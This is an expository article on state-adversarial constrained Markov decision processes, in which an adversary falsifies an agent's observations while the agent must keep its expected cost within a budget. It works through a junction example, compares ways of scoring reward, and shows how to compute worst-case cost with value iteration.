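# State-adversarial constrained Markov decision processes

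## Constrained decision processes and false observations

A state-adversarial constrained Markov decision process (SA-CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, earns reward, and must keep a second running total, the cost, within a budget. An adversary can falsify what the agent observes, within a set of permitted falsehoods, but does not change the surroundings themselves. For example, if a car steers by a falsified position signal, its actual position still determines whether it hits a wall.

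The model matters for tasks such as driving, robotics and power grid control. A policy that stays within its budget in simulation, where it observes the true state, can exceed it in deployment, where sensors err and attackers may interfere. The model combines two older ones: the constrained Markov decision process, which has a budget but assumes the agent observes the true state, and the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which allows false observations but has no budget.

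### States, actions and a budget

Constrained and state-adversarial decision processes both build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions over time. An MDP has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in the current state $s$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away contributes about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

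A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting. In its simplest form it is memoryless: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, whatever happened before. The value function measures how good a policy is from a given start,

$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

and $V_r^{\pi}(\mu)$ is its average when the first state comes from a distribution $\mu$.

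A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$, never negative, which marks whatever the designer wants to limit: damage, fuel, entries into unsafe states. The cost has its own value function $V_c^{\pi}$, with $c$ in place of $r$, and the designer sets a budget $\kappa$. The whole problem fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(\mu) \le \kappa .$$

A policy that meets the constraint is called feasible. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat the constrained MDP as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn reward within explicit limits. Their version allows several costs, each with its own threshold. The usual reference for the older underlying theory is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

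Note that the budget limits an expectation. A single unlucky run may cost far more than $\kappa$ without the policy breaking the constraint.

### A junction with true reports

A vehicle faces a junction at every step. The junction is clear or blocked with probability 1/2 each, independently of all earlier states and actions. The vehicle can "go" or "wait". Going always earns reward 1, and it incurs cost 1 if the junction is blocked and 0 if it is clear. Waiting has zero reward and zero cost. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 1$.

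A memoryless policy comes down to two numbers: $p$, the probability of going when the junction is clear, and $q$, the probability of going when it is blocked. The expected reward in one step is $(p+q)/2$ and the expected cost is $q/2$. Every step looks the same in advance, so the discounted totals are ten times as large:

$$V_r = 5p + 5q, \qquad V_c = 5q .$$

Going at a clear junction earns reward and incurs no cost, so $p = 1$. Going at a blocked junction also earns reward, so $q$ should be as large as the budget $5q \le 1$ allows, which is $q = 0.2$. The reward is then $5 + 1 = 6$ and the cost is 1. The table compares this policy with the four deterministic policies.

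| When clear | When blocked | Reward | Cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 0 | 0 | yes |
| go | wait | 5 | 0 | yes |
| wait | go | 5 | 5 | no |
| go | go | 10 | 5 | no |
| go | go with probability 0.2 | 6 | 1 | yes |

The best policy drives into a blocked junction one time in five because a budget above zero permits it. A designer who finds this unacceptable can set $\kappa = 0$, and the vehicle then goes back to waiting at every blocked junction, with a reward of 5.

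### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In an ordinary MDP the agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state at once. With a budget neither half of that statement holds in general. At the junction the best deterministic memoryless policy within the budget earns 5, and the coin is worth an extra 1. (Kushwaha and colleagues connect the need for randomising with the presence of several constraints, but one is plainly enough.)

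The general reason is easiest to see by counting visits. For any policy, let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. To compute it, take the probability that the agent is in $s$ and chooses $a$ at step $t$, weight that probability by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and add up the results over all steps. These shares, which the literature calls the occupancy measure, add up to 1. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through the consequence. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of the shares,

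$$(1-\gamma)V_r^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

and likewise for $c$, so the CMDP turns into a linear program: the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints.

At the junction, each state has a share of 0.5 whatever the vehicle does. The shares for going therefore satisfy $x(\text{clear}, \text{go}) \le 0.5$ and $x(\text{blocked}, \text{go}) \le 0.5$, and the budget adds $x(\text{blocked}, \text{go}) \le (1-\gamma)\kappa = 0.1$. The largest possible sum of the two is 0.6, and $0.6/(1-\gamma) = 6$, as before. The probability of going when blocked is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, also as before. Geometrically, the deterministic policies are the corners of a square, and the budget limit is a line that cuts the square between two corners and contains the best point.

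The same shares show that memory would not help. For any policy, even one that uses the entire past, the shares $x(s,a)$ define a memoryless policy $\pi'(a \mid s) = x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. This policy has the same shares as the original, and therefore the same reward and cost, so no policy of any kind earns more than 6 at the junction within a budget of 1. The argument requires the agent to see $s$, because $\pi'$ conditions on it, and an agent that receives false reports of $s$ cannot carry out $\pi'$.

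Meeting a budget takes very little randomising. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that if a problem with $M$ constraints has a feasible policy, then some optimal memoryless policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one would. With one budget, the agent needs to mix at most two actions in at most one state, which in the junction example is "blocked".

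A deterministic policy that depends on the time step can sometimes replace a randomised one. Suppose the vehicle goes at every clear junction, and enters a blocked one only at steps 0, 1 and 22. Its cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^{22}) \approx 0.999$ and its reward is about 5.999, with no randomness in its choices. So the claim that a CMDP requires randomising holds only for memoryless policies, at least when $\gamma$ is as high as it is here. This distinction has some practical importance. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions autonomous driving among the applications where randomised decisions are hard to defend, because they raise questions of accountability and explanation. Ruling them out reduces the achievable reward and also makes the problem harder to solve. Deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard in general,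 which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

The best value of $q$ also depends on the starting state. If the first junction were certain to be blocked, the cost of a memoryless policy would be $q + 4.5q = 5.5q$, and the budget would allow $q \approx 0.18$. If it were certain to be clear, the cost would be $4.5q$, and the budget would allow $q \approx 0.22$. An optimal policy for a CMDP is therefore optimal for a particular $\mu$, even if no one tampers with the observations.

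### False reports

A CMDP assumes that the agent observes the state correctly. Experiments from about 2017 onwards showed that small changes to an agent's inputs could severely reduce its reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a formal model of these attacks, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). It adds one element to the MDP, the perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains the states that the adversary may report when the true state is $s$.

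1. The process is in the true state $s$, which the adversary sees and the agent does not.
2. The adversary picks a report $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
3. The agent sees only the report, and draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$.
4. The reward depends on $a$ and the true state, and the next state comes from $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$. The report plays no further part.

The last step separates a false report from a real change of state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position. The plan would be safe if that position were correct, but the car is somewhere else and crashes.

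The set $B(s)$ limits what the adversary can report. Without this limit, the observations might carry no information. Zhang and colleagues intend the set to contain states near the true one, such as those within a sensor's margin of error. They also assume that the adversary follows a fixed deterministic rule based only on the current state, though they say their analysis covers random reports as well. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, keep the name and the order of events but let the adversary randomise from the outset. Both papers distinguish the SA-MDP from the partially observable MDP, the usual model of an agent with imperfect sensors. In a partially observable MDP, the probability of each observation is fixed in advance, whereas the adversary in an SA-MDP can choose its reports to exploit the agent's policy.

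The budget came in with Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*; Huan Zhang is an author of both this paper and the one that introduced the SA-MDP. Writing $\pi \circ \nu$ for the behaviour that results when policy $\pi$ receives reports from adversary $\nu$, they pose the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu) \le \kappa \quad \text{for every permitted } \nu .$$

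This is the SA-CMDP. The line fixes what the constraint demands, but leaves open under which adversary one should score the reward.

There is a convincing reason to treat the budget separately. Earlier work measured an attack by how much it reduced the reward, but an agent that has lost most of its reward may just be standing still, which harms no one. An attack can also raise reward and cost together, so an operator who watches only the reward gets no warning.

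Liu and colleagues call a problem "tempting" if some policy over the budget would earn more reward than the best policy within it. The junction is tempting, since always going earns 10. They prove that an optimal policy in a tempting problem uses its entire budget, provided the agent may mix whole policies. Suppose an optimal policy had an expected cost below $\kappa$. The agent could then choose at random, once at the start, between following that policy throughout and following the over-budget one. If the probability of choosing the over-budget policy is small enough, the expected cost stays within $\kappa$ while the expected reward rises, so the original policy was not optimal. Optimising against true reports therefore leaves no margin, and any false reports that raise the expected cost put the policy over budget.

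The combined model has no settled name. Liu and colleagues refer to "observational robust safe RL", and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, refer to robust constrained reinforcement learning. An appendix to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) lists the work of Liu and colleagues under "Constrained MDP on State Observation". *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* uses a similar name, "constrained observation-robust Markov decision process", but the constraints in its abstract are on the policy, so its model is at most closely related. The combined model's identifying features are a bounded set of false observations, transitions that depend on the true state, and a limit on expected cost.

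Now suppose an adversary can report either state, whatever the truth. The vehicle keeps the policy that was best under true reports: it always goes when the report is "clear", and goes one time in five when the report is "blocked". Under true reports, that policy earned a reward of 6 at a cost of 1, which used the whole budget. The probability of going now depends on the report, but the cost still depends on the junction's true state. How far can the adversary raise the cost, and what happens to the reward?

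## Specifying the model: what the adversary may do and what the budget covers

If the adversary may tell both lies, it can raise the vehicle's cost from 1 to 5 by reporting "clear" at every blocked junction. The vehicle then earns a reward of 10 if the adversary tells the truth at clear junctions, because the vehicle always goes, and 6 if the adversary lies there too. An adversary that always reports "blocked" cuts the reward to 2 and leaves the cost at 1.

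The damage from false reports depends on which ones the adversary may send, what it knows, and whether it is trying to raise the cost or lower the reward. Anyone who uses the model has to settle these points before computing the damage, and the main papers settle them differently.

### Which false reports are possible

For numerical states, the usual perturbation set is a ball around the true state. Liu and colleagues use

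$$B(s) = \{\, s' : \|s' - s\|_p \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the radius and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ determines how errors in several coordinates combine. With $p = 2$ the norm is ordinary distance. With $p = \infty$ only the largest single error counts, so every coordinate may be off by $\epsilon$ at once. The two choices drift apart as states get larger: with 100 coordinates, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.05 includes points at an ordinary distance of 0.5. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used the $\ell_\infty$ ball, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ for simulated cars and 0.025 for simulated drones and ant-like robots. A single radius also presumes comparable units, since 0.05 means five centimetres for a position in metres and about three degrees for an angle in radians.

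Many agents receive camera images, which an attacker would alter. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) places the ball around the image and keeps the state, such as the positions of nearby vehicles, separate from it. Its training runs allowed each pixel to change by one to three of its 255 brightness steps. Turning such a ball into a set $B(s)$ of states requires working out which positions the perception software could infer from the altered images, which the radius alone does not determine.

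The alternative is a task-specific list. Zhang and colleagues define $B(s)$ generally enough to allow one, and for a problem with a handful of states it is the natural choice. Lists can also describe one-sided errors, which a ball of fixed radius cannot. If $s'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $s$, then $s$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $s'$, so any confusion that a ball permits in one direction it permits in the other. But a sensor may well give false alarms and never miss an obstacle. At the junction, that is

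$$B(\text{clear}) = \{\text{clear}, \text{blocked}\}, \qquad B(\text{blocked}) = \{\text{blocked}\}.$$

This will be called the false-alarm version. In the two-lie version, both sets contain both states.

Enlarging the adversary's set of options can only raise a policy's worst-case cost or leave it unchanged. A policy that stays within budget under one set therefore does so under every subset, but guarding against a larger set can reduce the reward. In the two-lie version, a memoryless policy's worst-case cost is five times the larger of its two probabilities of going. Both probabilities must be at most 0.2 to meet the budget, so the vehicle earns at most 2 even when every report is true. In the false-alarm version, the vehicle can safely trust the report "clear", and its reward under true reports is 6 again. A designer who can rule out missed obstacles, perhaps by adding a second sensor,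 triples the reward the budget allows when reports are true.

### What the adversary knows and remembers

The adversary in these models knows the true state, the transition probabilities and the agent's policy. It does not know which action the agent will draw from that policy, because the agent draws it after receiving the report. At the junction, the adversary knows that the vehicle goes with probability 0.2 after a report of "blocked", but it cannot send that report only on the occasions when the vehicle will go.

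Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed, deterministic adversary without memory because many attacks compute a perturbation from the current input and the agent's neural network. The network does not change after training, so the same state always leads to the same false report. They leave adversaries with memory to future work.

This assumption does not weaken the adversary as long as the agent is memoryless too. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its "actions" are the permitted reports, and an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. Liu and colleagues prove that, among adversaries that maximise cost or reward, no randomising adversary does better than the best deterministic one. The argument fails if the agent remembers past reports, because a report can then affect actions much later, and the adversary may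 need to remember its own past reports. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore give both sides a full memory. Their adversary also learns every action the agent takes.

A guarantee against the informed adversary also covers random noise within the same set. This makes the assumption useful even though sensor faults are not targeted and such an adversary may be rare. A guarantee against random noise, however, does not extend to the adversary. On a simulated task in which a car had to run fast between two boundaries, a policy that Liu and colleagues had trained under random noise incurred no cost when observations were accurate, but about 184 per episode under an attack designed to maximise cost.

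### Whether successive perturbations are linked

So far the adversary may choose each report without regard to the last. A position reading could be a metre too far left at one step and a metre too far right at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that real disturbances rarely change so abruptly. Wind that blows hard from one direction will probably blow from a similar direction a moment later, and an agent that prepares for instant reversals may be needlessly cautious.

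They add a second limit. Let $p_t = \tilde{s}_t - s_t$ be the perturbation at step $t$, where $\tilde{s}_t$ is the report. A temporally linked adversary (they call it "temporally-coupled") must satisfy both

$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar{\epsilon}.$$

The first condition keeps the perturbation inside the usual ball of radius $\epsilon$, and the second limits how much it can change in one step to $\bar{\epsilon}$. Two perturbations inside the ball can differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so the second condition has no effect once $\bar{\epsilon}$ reaches $2\epsilon$. Liang and colleagues mostly set $\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon/5$. If $\epsilon$ is one metre, the adversary then needs ten steps to move a reading from one metre too far left to one metre too far right.

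Xu and colleagues combine this idea with a cost budget but let the link loosen over time. Their limit follows $\bar{\epsilon}_t = \bar{\epsilon}_{t-1} + \alpha \|p_{t-1}\|$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so it grows whenever the adversary perturbs anything and never shrinks. In the one-metre example, with a starting limit of 0.2 and $\alpha = 0.1$, an adversary that always uses its full metre raises the limit by 0.1 per step. After 18 steps the limit reaches 2 and no longer has any effect, so in a long task the link restricts such an adversary only at the start.

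Linking cannot make the adversary stronger, since an unlinked adversary could choose all the same perturbations. Yet Liang and colleagues found that a simulated robot trained to withstand unlinked perturbations tended to fall to one side under linked ones. The most likely reason, which they suggest themselves, is that linking narrows the search, so an attack algorithm finds damaging sequences it would otherwise miss. If so, the result is mainly evidence that attack searches can fall well short of the true worst case.

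The link also complicates the calculation, because what the adversary may report now depends on its previous perturbation. The worst case at each step is therefore a function of the pair $(s_t, p_{t-1})$ rather than of the true state alone. Xu and colleagues avoid this by defining their worst-case cost as a maximum over all actions that a report within the ball could cause, whatever the previous perturbation was. This gives an upper bound on the harm that a linked adversary can do, though the bound may be loose.

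### What the agent remembers and whether it sees its costs

The agent's memory is also a modelling choice, because "the best policy" means the best policy in some permitted class. Wu and colleagues note that an agent with imperfect observations should in general use its whole observation history, but they restrict their policies to the latest observation to simplify the exposition. Memory lets an agent notice suspicious patterns, such as twenty "blocked" reports in a row, which have a probability of about one in a million at a junction where no one tampers with the reports.

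The model must also specify whether the agent sees its own costs as they occur, a choice that is easier to overlook. Seeing them can undo part of the deception that the model assumes. For example, if the vehicle receives the report "clear", goes, and incurs a cost of 1, the cost reveals that the junction was blocked and the report was false.

The literature on partially observable MDPs usually does not let the agent's actions depend on its reward. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) justifies this on the grounds that an agent that does not know the state does not know its reward either. Cao and Guo (2007), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes With Reward Information*, study the case in which the agent does see its rewards. They point out that the reward history carries information about the hidden state, and that an optimal policy that uses this information does at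 least as well as one that ignores it.

With a budget, "at least as well" can mean much better. In the two-lie junction, a vehicle that sees its costs can go whenever the report is "clear" until it incurs its first cost, then wait forever. No adversary can push its total cost above 1. If the reports are all true, it incurs no cost and earns 5.

Without cost signals, no policy can do this, however good its memory. Compare an adversary that always tells the truth with one that always swaps the two reports. Clear and blocked junctions are equally likely, so the reports look the same in both cases and the vehicle behaves the same way. Let $G_c$ be the expected discounted number of times it goes after "clear", and $G_b$ the number after "blocked". The cost is $G_b$ under the honest adversary and $G_c$ under the swapping one. The budget must hold in both cases, so each number is at most 1, and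 the reward $G_c + G_b$ is at most 2. Seeing its costs therefore raises what the vehicle can earn under true reports from 2 to at least 5. (The stopping vehicle has no such luck against an adversary that reports "blocked" forever, because it then never goes and earns nothing.)

Which assumption is right depends on the task. A car can detect that it has crashed, but it may not be able to detect that it passed a cyclist too closely if the same faulty sensor measures the gap. Kaplowitz and colleagues treat the reward as unobserved in the game they solve. The question hardly arises in training, because a simulator can record the true state and cost at every step. Wu and colleagues rely on this difference between training and deployment.

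### Three ways to score the reward

The definition of the SA-CMDP still does not specify which adversary applies to the reward. In equation (5) of the paper by Liu and colleagues, "for every $\nu$" applies only to the constraint, so the $\nu$ in the objective is unspecified. Applying the phrase to the objective as well would not help, because that would define a separate best policy for each adversary, and the agent does not know which one it faces.

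There are at least three ways to complete the definition, all with the same worst-case budget.

1. Reward under true reports: maximise $V_r^{\pi}(\mu)$.
2. Worst-case reward: maximise $\min_{\nu} V_r^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu)$, where this adversary need not be the one that maximises the cost.
3. Reward under the cost-maximising adversary: maximise $V_r^{\pi \circ \nu_c}(\mu)$, where $\nu_c$ is an adversary that maximises $V_c^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu)$.

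The first two closely resemble objectives from work on uncertain transition probabilities. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, define one objective with ordinary reward and worst-case cost, and another with worst-case reward and worst-case cost, each under its own transition model. They recommend the version with ordinary reward where disturbances should affect the constraint much more than the reward. Wu and colleagues also favour ordinary reward, arguing that attacks are rare and that during one, the car's efficiency matters little as long as it does not crash.

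The third way comes from training. Liu and colleagues convert their problem into the expression $V_r^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu) - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu) - \kappa)$, where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ penalises cost above the budget $\kappa$. The same adversary $\nu$ appears in both terms, so when they generate the training data with a cost-maximising adversary, they optimise whatever reward the policy earns under that adversary.

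The false-alarm junction shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the vehicle keeps the policy that is optimal under true reports, and the adversary misreports a clear junction with probability $\beta$. The reward is then $6 - 4\beta$. The cost is always 1, because the vehicle incurs costs only at blocked junctions and the adversary must report those truthfully.

| Reports at clear junctions | Reward | Cost |
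|---|---|---|
| always "clear" ($\beta = 0$) | 6 | 1 |
| each equally often ($\beta = 0.5$) | 4 | 1 |
| always "blocked" ($\beta = 1$) | 2 | 1 |

This policy has value 6 under the first objective and 2 under the second. It has no definite value under the third, because every row maximises the cost. A cost-maximising adversary is therefore indifferent between the rows, and the reward may be anything from 2 to 6.

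Realistic costs might break this tie, but that would make the problem worse, because the reward would then depend on which action carries a negligible cost. If going at a clear junction has a cost of 0.001, the cost-maximising adversary wants the vehicle to go, so it reports truthfully and the reward is about 6. If waiting at a clear junction has that cost instead, the adversary reports "blocked" every time and the reward is about 2.

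The third objective can also make a policy look more robust than it is, because the score can rise under attack. On the car task mentioned above, Liu and colleagues trained a policy against a cost-maximising attack. It earned about 506 per episode with accurate observations and about 553 under that attack.

The second objective also has a weakness, because policies with the same worst-case reward can earn different rewards under true reports. At the false-alarm junction, the budget limits the probability of going on "blocked" to 0.2. The worst-case reward is then 2 for any probability of going on "clear" between 0.2 and 1, since the adversary can withhold the "clear" report altogether. Under true reports, these policies earn from 2 to 6, so it makes sense to use the first objective to choose among them. No policy, with or without memory, can guarantee more than 2. If every report is "blocked",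 the vehicle goes at clear and blocked junctions equally often, so its reward is twice its cost, and its cost may not exceed 1.

### What a budget guarantees about a single run

Because the budget limits only an average, it guarantees little about any single run. At an honest junction, the vehicle that proceeds on "blocked" with probability 0.2 meets its budget, yet about 88% of its runs include at least one entry into a blocked junction within the first 20 steps. The budget alone limits only how often large totals occur. Since costs are never negative, the probability that the discounted total reaches $k$ is at most $\kappa/k$. With a budget of 1, at most half of all runs can have a total of 2 or more, but the bound gives no limit for levels of 1 or less.

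Wu and colleagues impose a different kind of rule. They name a set of unsafe states and require that the agent never enters any of them within a fixed number of steps, whatever perturbations the adversary chooses within its ball. In their simulated highway, a state is unsafe if the car has collided or is within one unit of distance of another vehicle. A policy that satisfies this rule has no unsafe run at all, as long as the model is right and the run is no longer than the stated horizon. (Certifying that a trained network satisfies it is a separate problem.)

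When each visit to an unsafe state costs 1 and the budget is zero, the SA-CMDP reduces to the never-enter rule, because the expected cost is zero only if the probability of a visit is zero. The next table gives the best reward the vehicle can achieve at the junction under each rule when it does not see its costs. "True" is the reward under true reports, and "worst" is the worst-case reward.

| Permitted lies | Budget of 1, true | Budget of 1, worst | Never enter, true | Never enter, worst |
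|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| false alarms only | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| both lies | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the adversary may tell both lies, any report might conceal a blocked junction, so a vehicle can be sure of never entering one only if it never moves. A rule that forbids every violation can also be impossible to satisfy. Wu and colleagues assume that each action has a predictable result, but if brakes fail once in a million steps, no policy can guarantee that the car never hits anything. A policy may still keep the expected number of collisions within a small budget.

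Other rules lie between the two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run. It relates this limit to expected cost by showing that the probability of at least one unsafe visit is no greater than the expected number of such visits. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of an unsafe visit can therefore limit the expected number to 0.05. With discounting, the budget has to be smaller. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a visit in the last of 20 steps counts for $0.9^{19} \approx 0.135$, so a budget of $0.05 \times 0.135 \approx 0.007$ is enough to ensure the 5% limit over those 20 steps. A policy that stays within this budget under every adversary also meets the 5% limit under every adversary.

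Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train robots to avoid collisions with a prescribed probability, note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with a suitable cost, a limit on expected cost implies a limit on the probability of an unsafe visit, but not the reverse. For example, an agent that enters an unsafe region in one run out of 100 and then stays there for 1,000 steps has only a 1% chance of an unsafe visit, but it spends an average of 10 steps per run in the unsafe region.

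Wachi and colleagues also discuss a budget that must hold in every run, with probability 1. An agent can meet it by tracking the remaining budget: it starts with $\kappa$, subtracts each cost, and divides the result by $\gamma$ to express it in the next step's terms. To do this, the agent must observe its costs. The vehicle that waits forever after its first cost is a crude example of such an agent.

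Discounting late costs weakens even this stricter rule. At the junction, all possible costs from step 22 onwards add up to at most $10 \times 0.9^{22} \approx 0.985$, so a vehicle that has avoided every cost until then can ignore all later reports and still stay within a budget of 1. For harms that are as bad later as now, it is more accurate to add up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps.

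### The specification for the calculations that follow

The calculations from here on use the second objective with an expected-cost budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu}\; V_r^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\nu'}\; V_c^{\pi \circ \nu'}(\mu) \le \kappa .$$

The starting distribution $\mu$ is fixed, since even without false reports the best policy under a budget can depend on it. Both adversaries know the true state and the policy, and their perturbations are not linked across steps. The agent acts on the reported states and does not see its costs or rewards while running.

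Because $\nu$ and $\nu'$ are separate, the reward and the cost each have a definite value for every policy, which is not the case under the third objective. The two worst cases also need not occur together. For the policy that was best under true reports, one two-lie adversary raises the cost to 5 and a different one cuts the reward to 2.

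## Computing the worst-case cost of a given policy

The junction is small enough that we can find the worst lies by inspection. In most problems, a lie also affects where the agent goes next, and a lie that does no harm now may lead the agent to a state where a later lie does. The adversary therefore has to plan ahead. If the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless, standard MDP methods can solve this planning problem.

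### The adversary's own decision problem

To the adversary, the agent is part of the surroundings. The adversary chooses its report $\tilde{s}$ before the agent draws an action, so it can only plan with averages over the draw:

$$\hat{c}(s,\tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\,c(s,a), \qquad \hat{p}(s' \mid s,\tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\,p(s' \mid s,a).$$

These two functions define an MDP whose states are the true states, whose actions are the permitted reports, and whose "reward" is the agent's expected cost. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the version in which the adversary earns the negative of the agent's reward, and Liu and colleagues describe the version in which it earns the agent's cost. In both papers, the adversary can report any state but receives a large penalty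 for reporting one outside $B(s)$, which has the same effect as forbidding those reports.

### The worst-case cost operator

Let $V(s)$ be any guess at the worst-case cost from each true state. Looking one step ahead gives a better guess:

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s) = \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \Big[ c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big].$$

This is the worst-case cost operator. It is a contraction, which means that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose that $U$ and $V$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, and let $\tilde{s}^*$ be the report that attains the maximum for $U$ in state $s$. The adversary could send the same report if the guess were $V$, so

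$$(\mathcal{T}U)(s) - (\mathcal{T}V)(s) \le \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}^*) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,[U(s') - V(s')] \le \gamma d .$$

Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the same bound on the difference with its sign reversed. Applying the operator therefore multiplies the largest difference between the two functions by at most $\gamma$, and applying it repeatedly from any starting guess converges to $V^*$, the only function it leaves unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove this for cost in their Lemma 3. Zhang and colleagues had proved it in 2020 for an adversary that minimises reward, with a minimum in place of the maximum.

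It remains to show that $V^*$ is the worst-case cost. Because $V^*(s)$ is a maximum over reports, no report can make the expected cost of the current step, plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V^*$ at the next state, exceed $V^*(s)$. Applying this $T$ times gives, for any adversary,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le V^*(s_0) - \gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_T)] \le V^*(s_0).$$

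The last step holds because costs are never negative. As $T$ grows, the left side approaches the full discounted cost, so no adversary can cause a cost above $V^*(s_0)$. If an adversary always sends the report that attains the maximum, the first inequality becomes an equality and the term with $\gamma^T$ goes to zero, so this adversary causes a cost of exactly $V^*(s_0)$.

That adversary is deterministic and memoryless, and the derivation shows that no adversary can cause a higher cost by randomising or remembering the past. The same adversary is worst from every starting state, so the worst-case cost for a starting distribution $\mu$ is the average of $V^*(s)$ under $\mu$.

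### Value iteration and when to stop

With a finite list of states, the operator translates directly into a procedure known as value iteration.

1. Set $V_0(s) = 0$ for every true state.
2. For each state and action, compute $q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')$.
3. For each true state, average $q(s,a)$ over the agent's actions under each permitted report, and keep the largest average as $V_{k+1}(s)$.
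4. Let $\delta$ be the largest increase from $V_k$ to $V_{k+1}$ in any state. Stop when $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ is small enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

Because the procedure starts from zero, $V_k$ is the largest cost that an adversary can cause in the first $k$ steps, and it never exceeds $V^*$. All later increases together come to at most $\gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This gives limits on both sides:

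$$V_{k+1}(s) \;\le\; V^*(s) \;\le\; V_{k+1}(s) + \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The lower limit can prove that a policy exceeds its budget, but only the upper limit can prove that it does not.

In the two-lie junction, the policy that was optimal under true reports always goes on "clear" and goes with probability 0.2 on "blocked". The average of $V_k$ over the two states is 0.5 after one round, 0.95 after two and 1.355 after three, so three rounds are enough to show that the policy can break a budget of 1. The upper limit is already exact after two rounds. Both values rise by 0.45 in the second round, so the limit is $0.95 + 9 \times 0.45 = 5$. This equals the average of the final values, which are 4.5 from a clear junction and 5.5 from a blocked one.

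The calculation can also measure how much falsification a policy tolerates. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) uses the fact that a larger set of perturbations never helps the agent, so an interval search can find the largest tolerable radius with one worst-case calculation for each radius tried. In the junction example, suppose the adversary can misreport each state with probability at most $\delta$. The policy above then has a worst-case cost of $1 + 4\delta$, which exceeds the budget for any $\delta > 0$. A policy that never goes when the report is "blocked" has a worst-case cost of $5\delta$, which stays within budget as long as the adversary hides at most one blocked junction in five.

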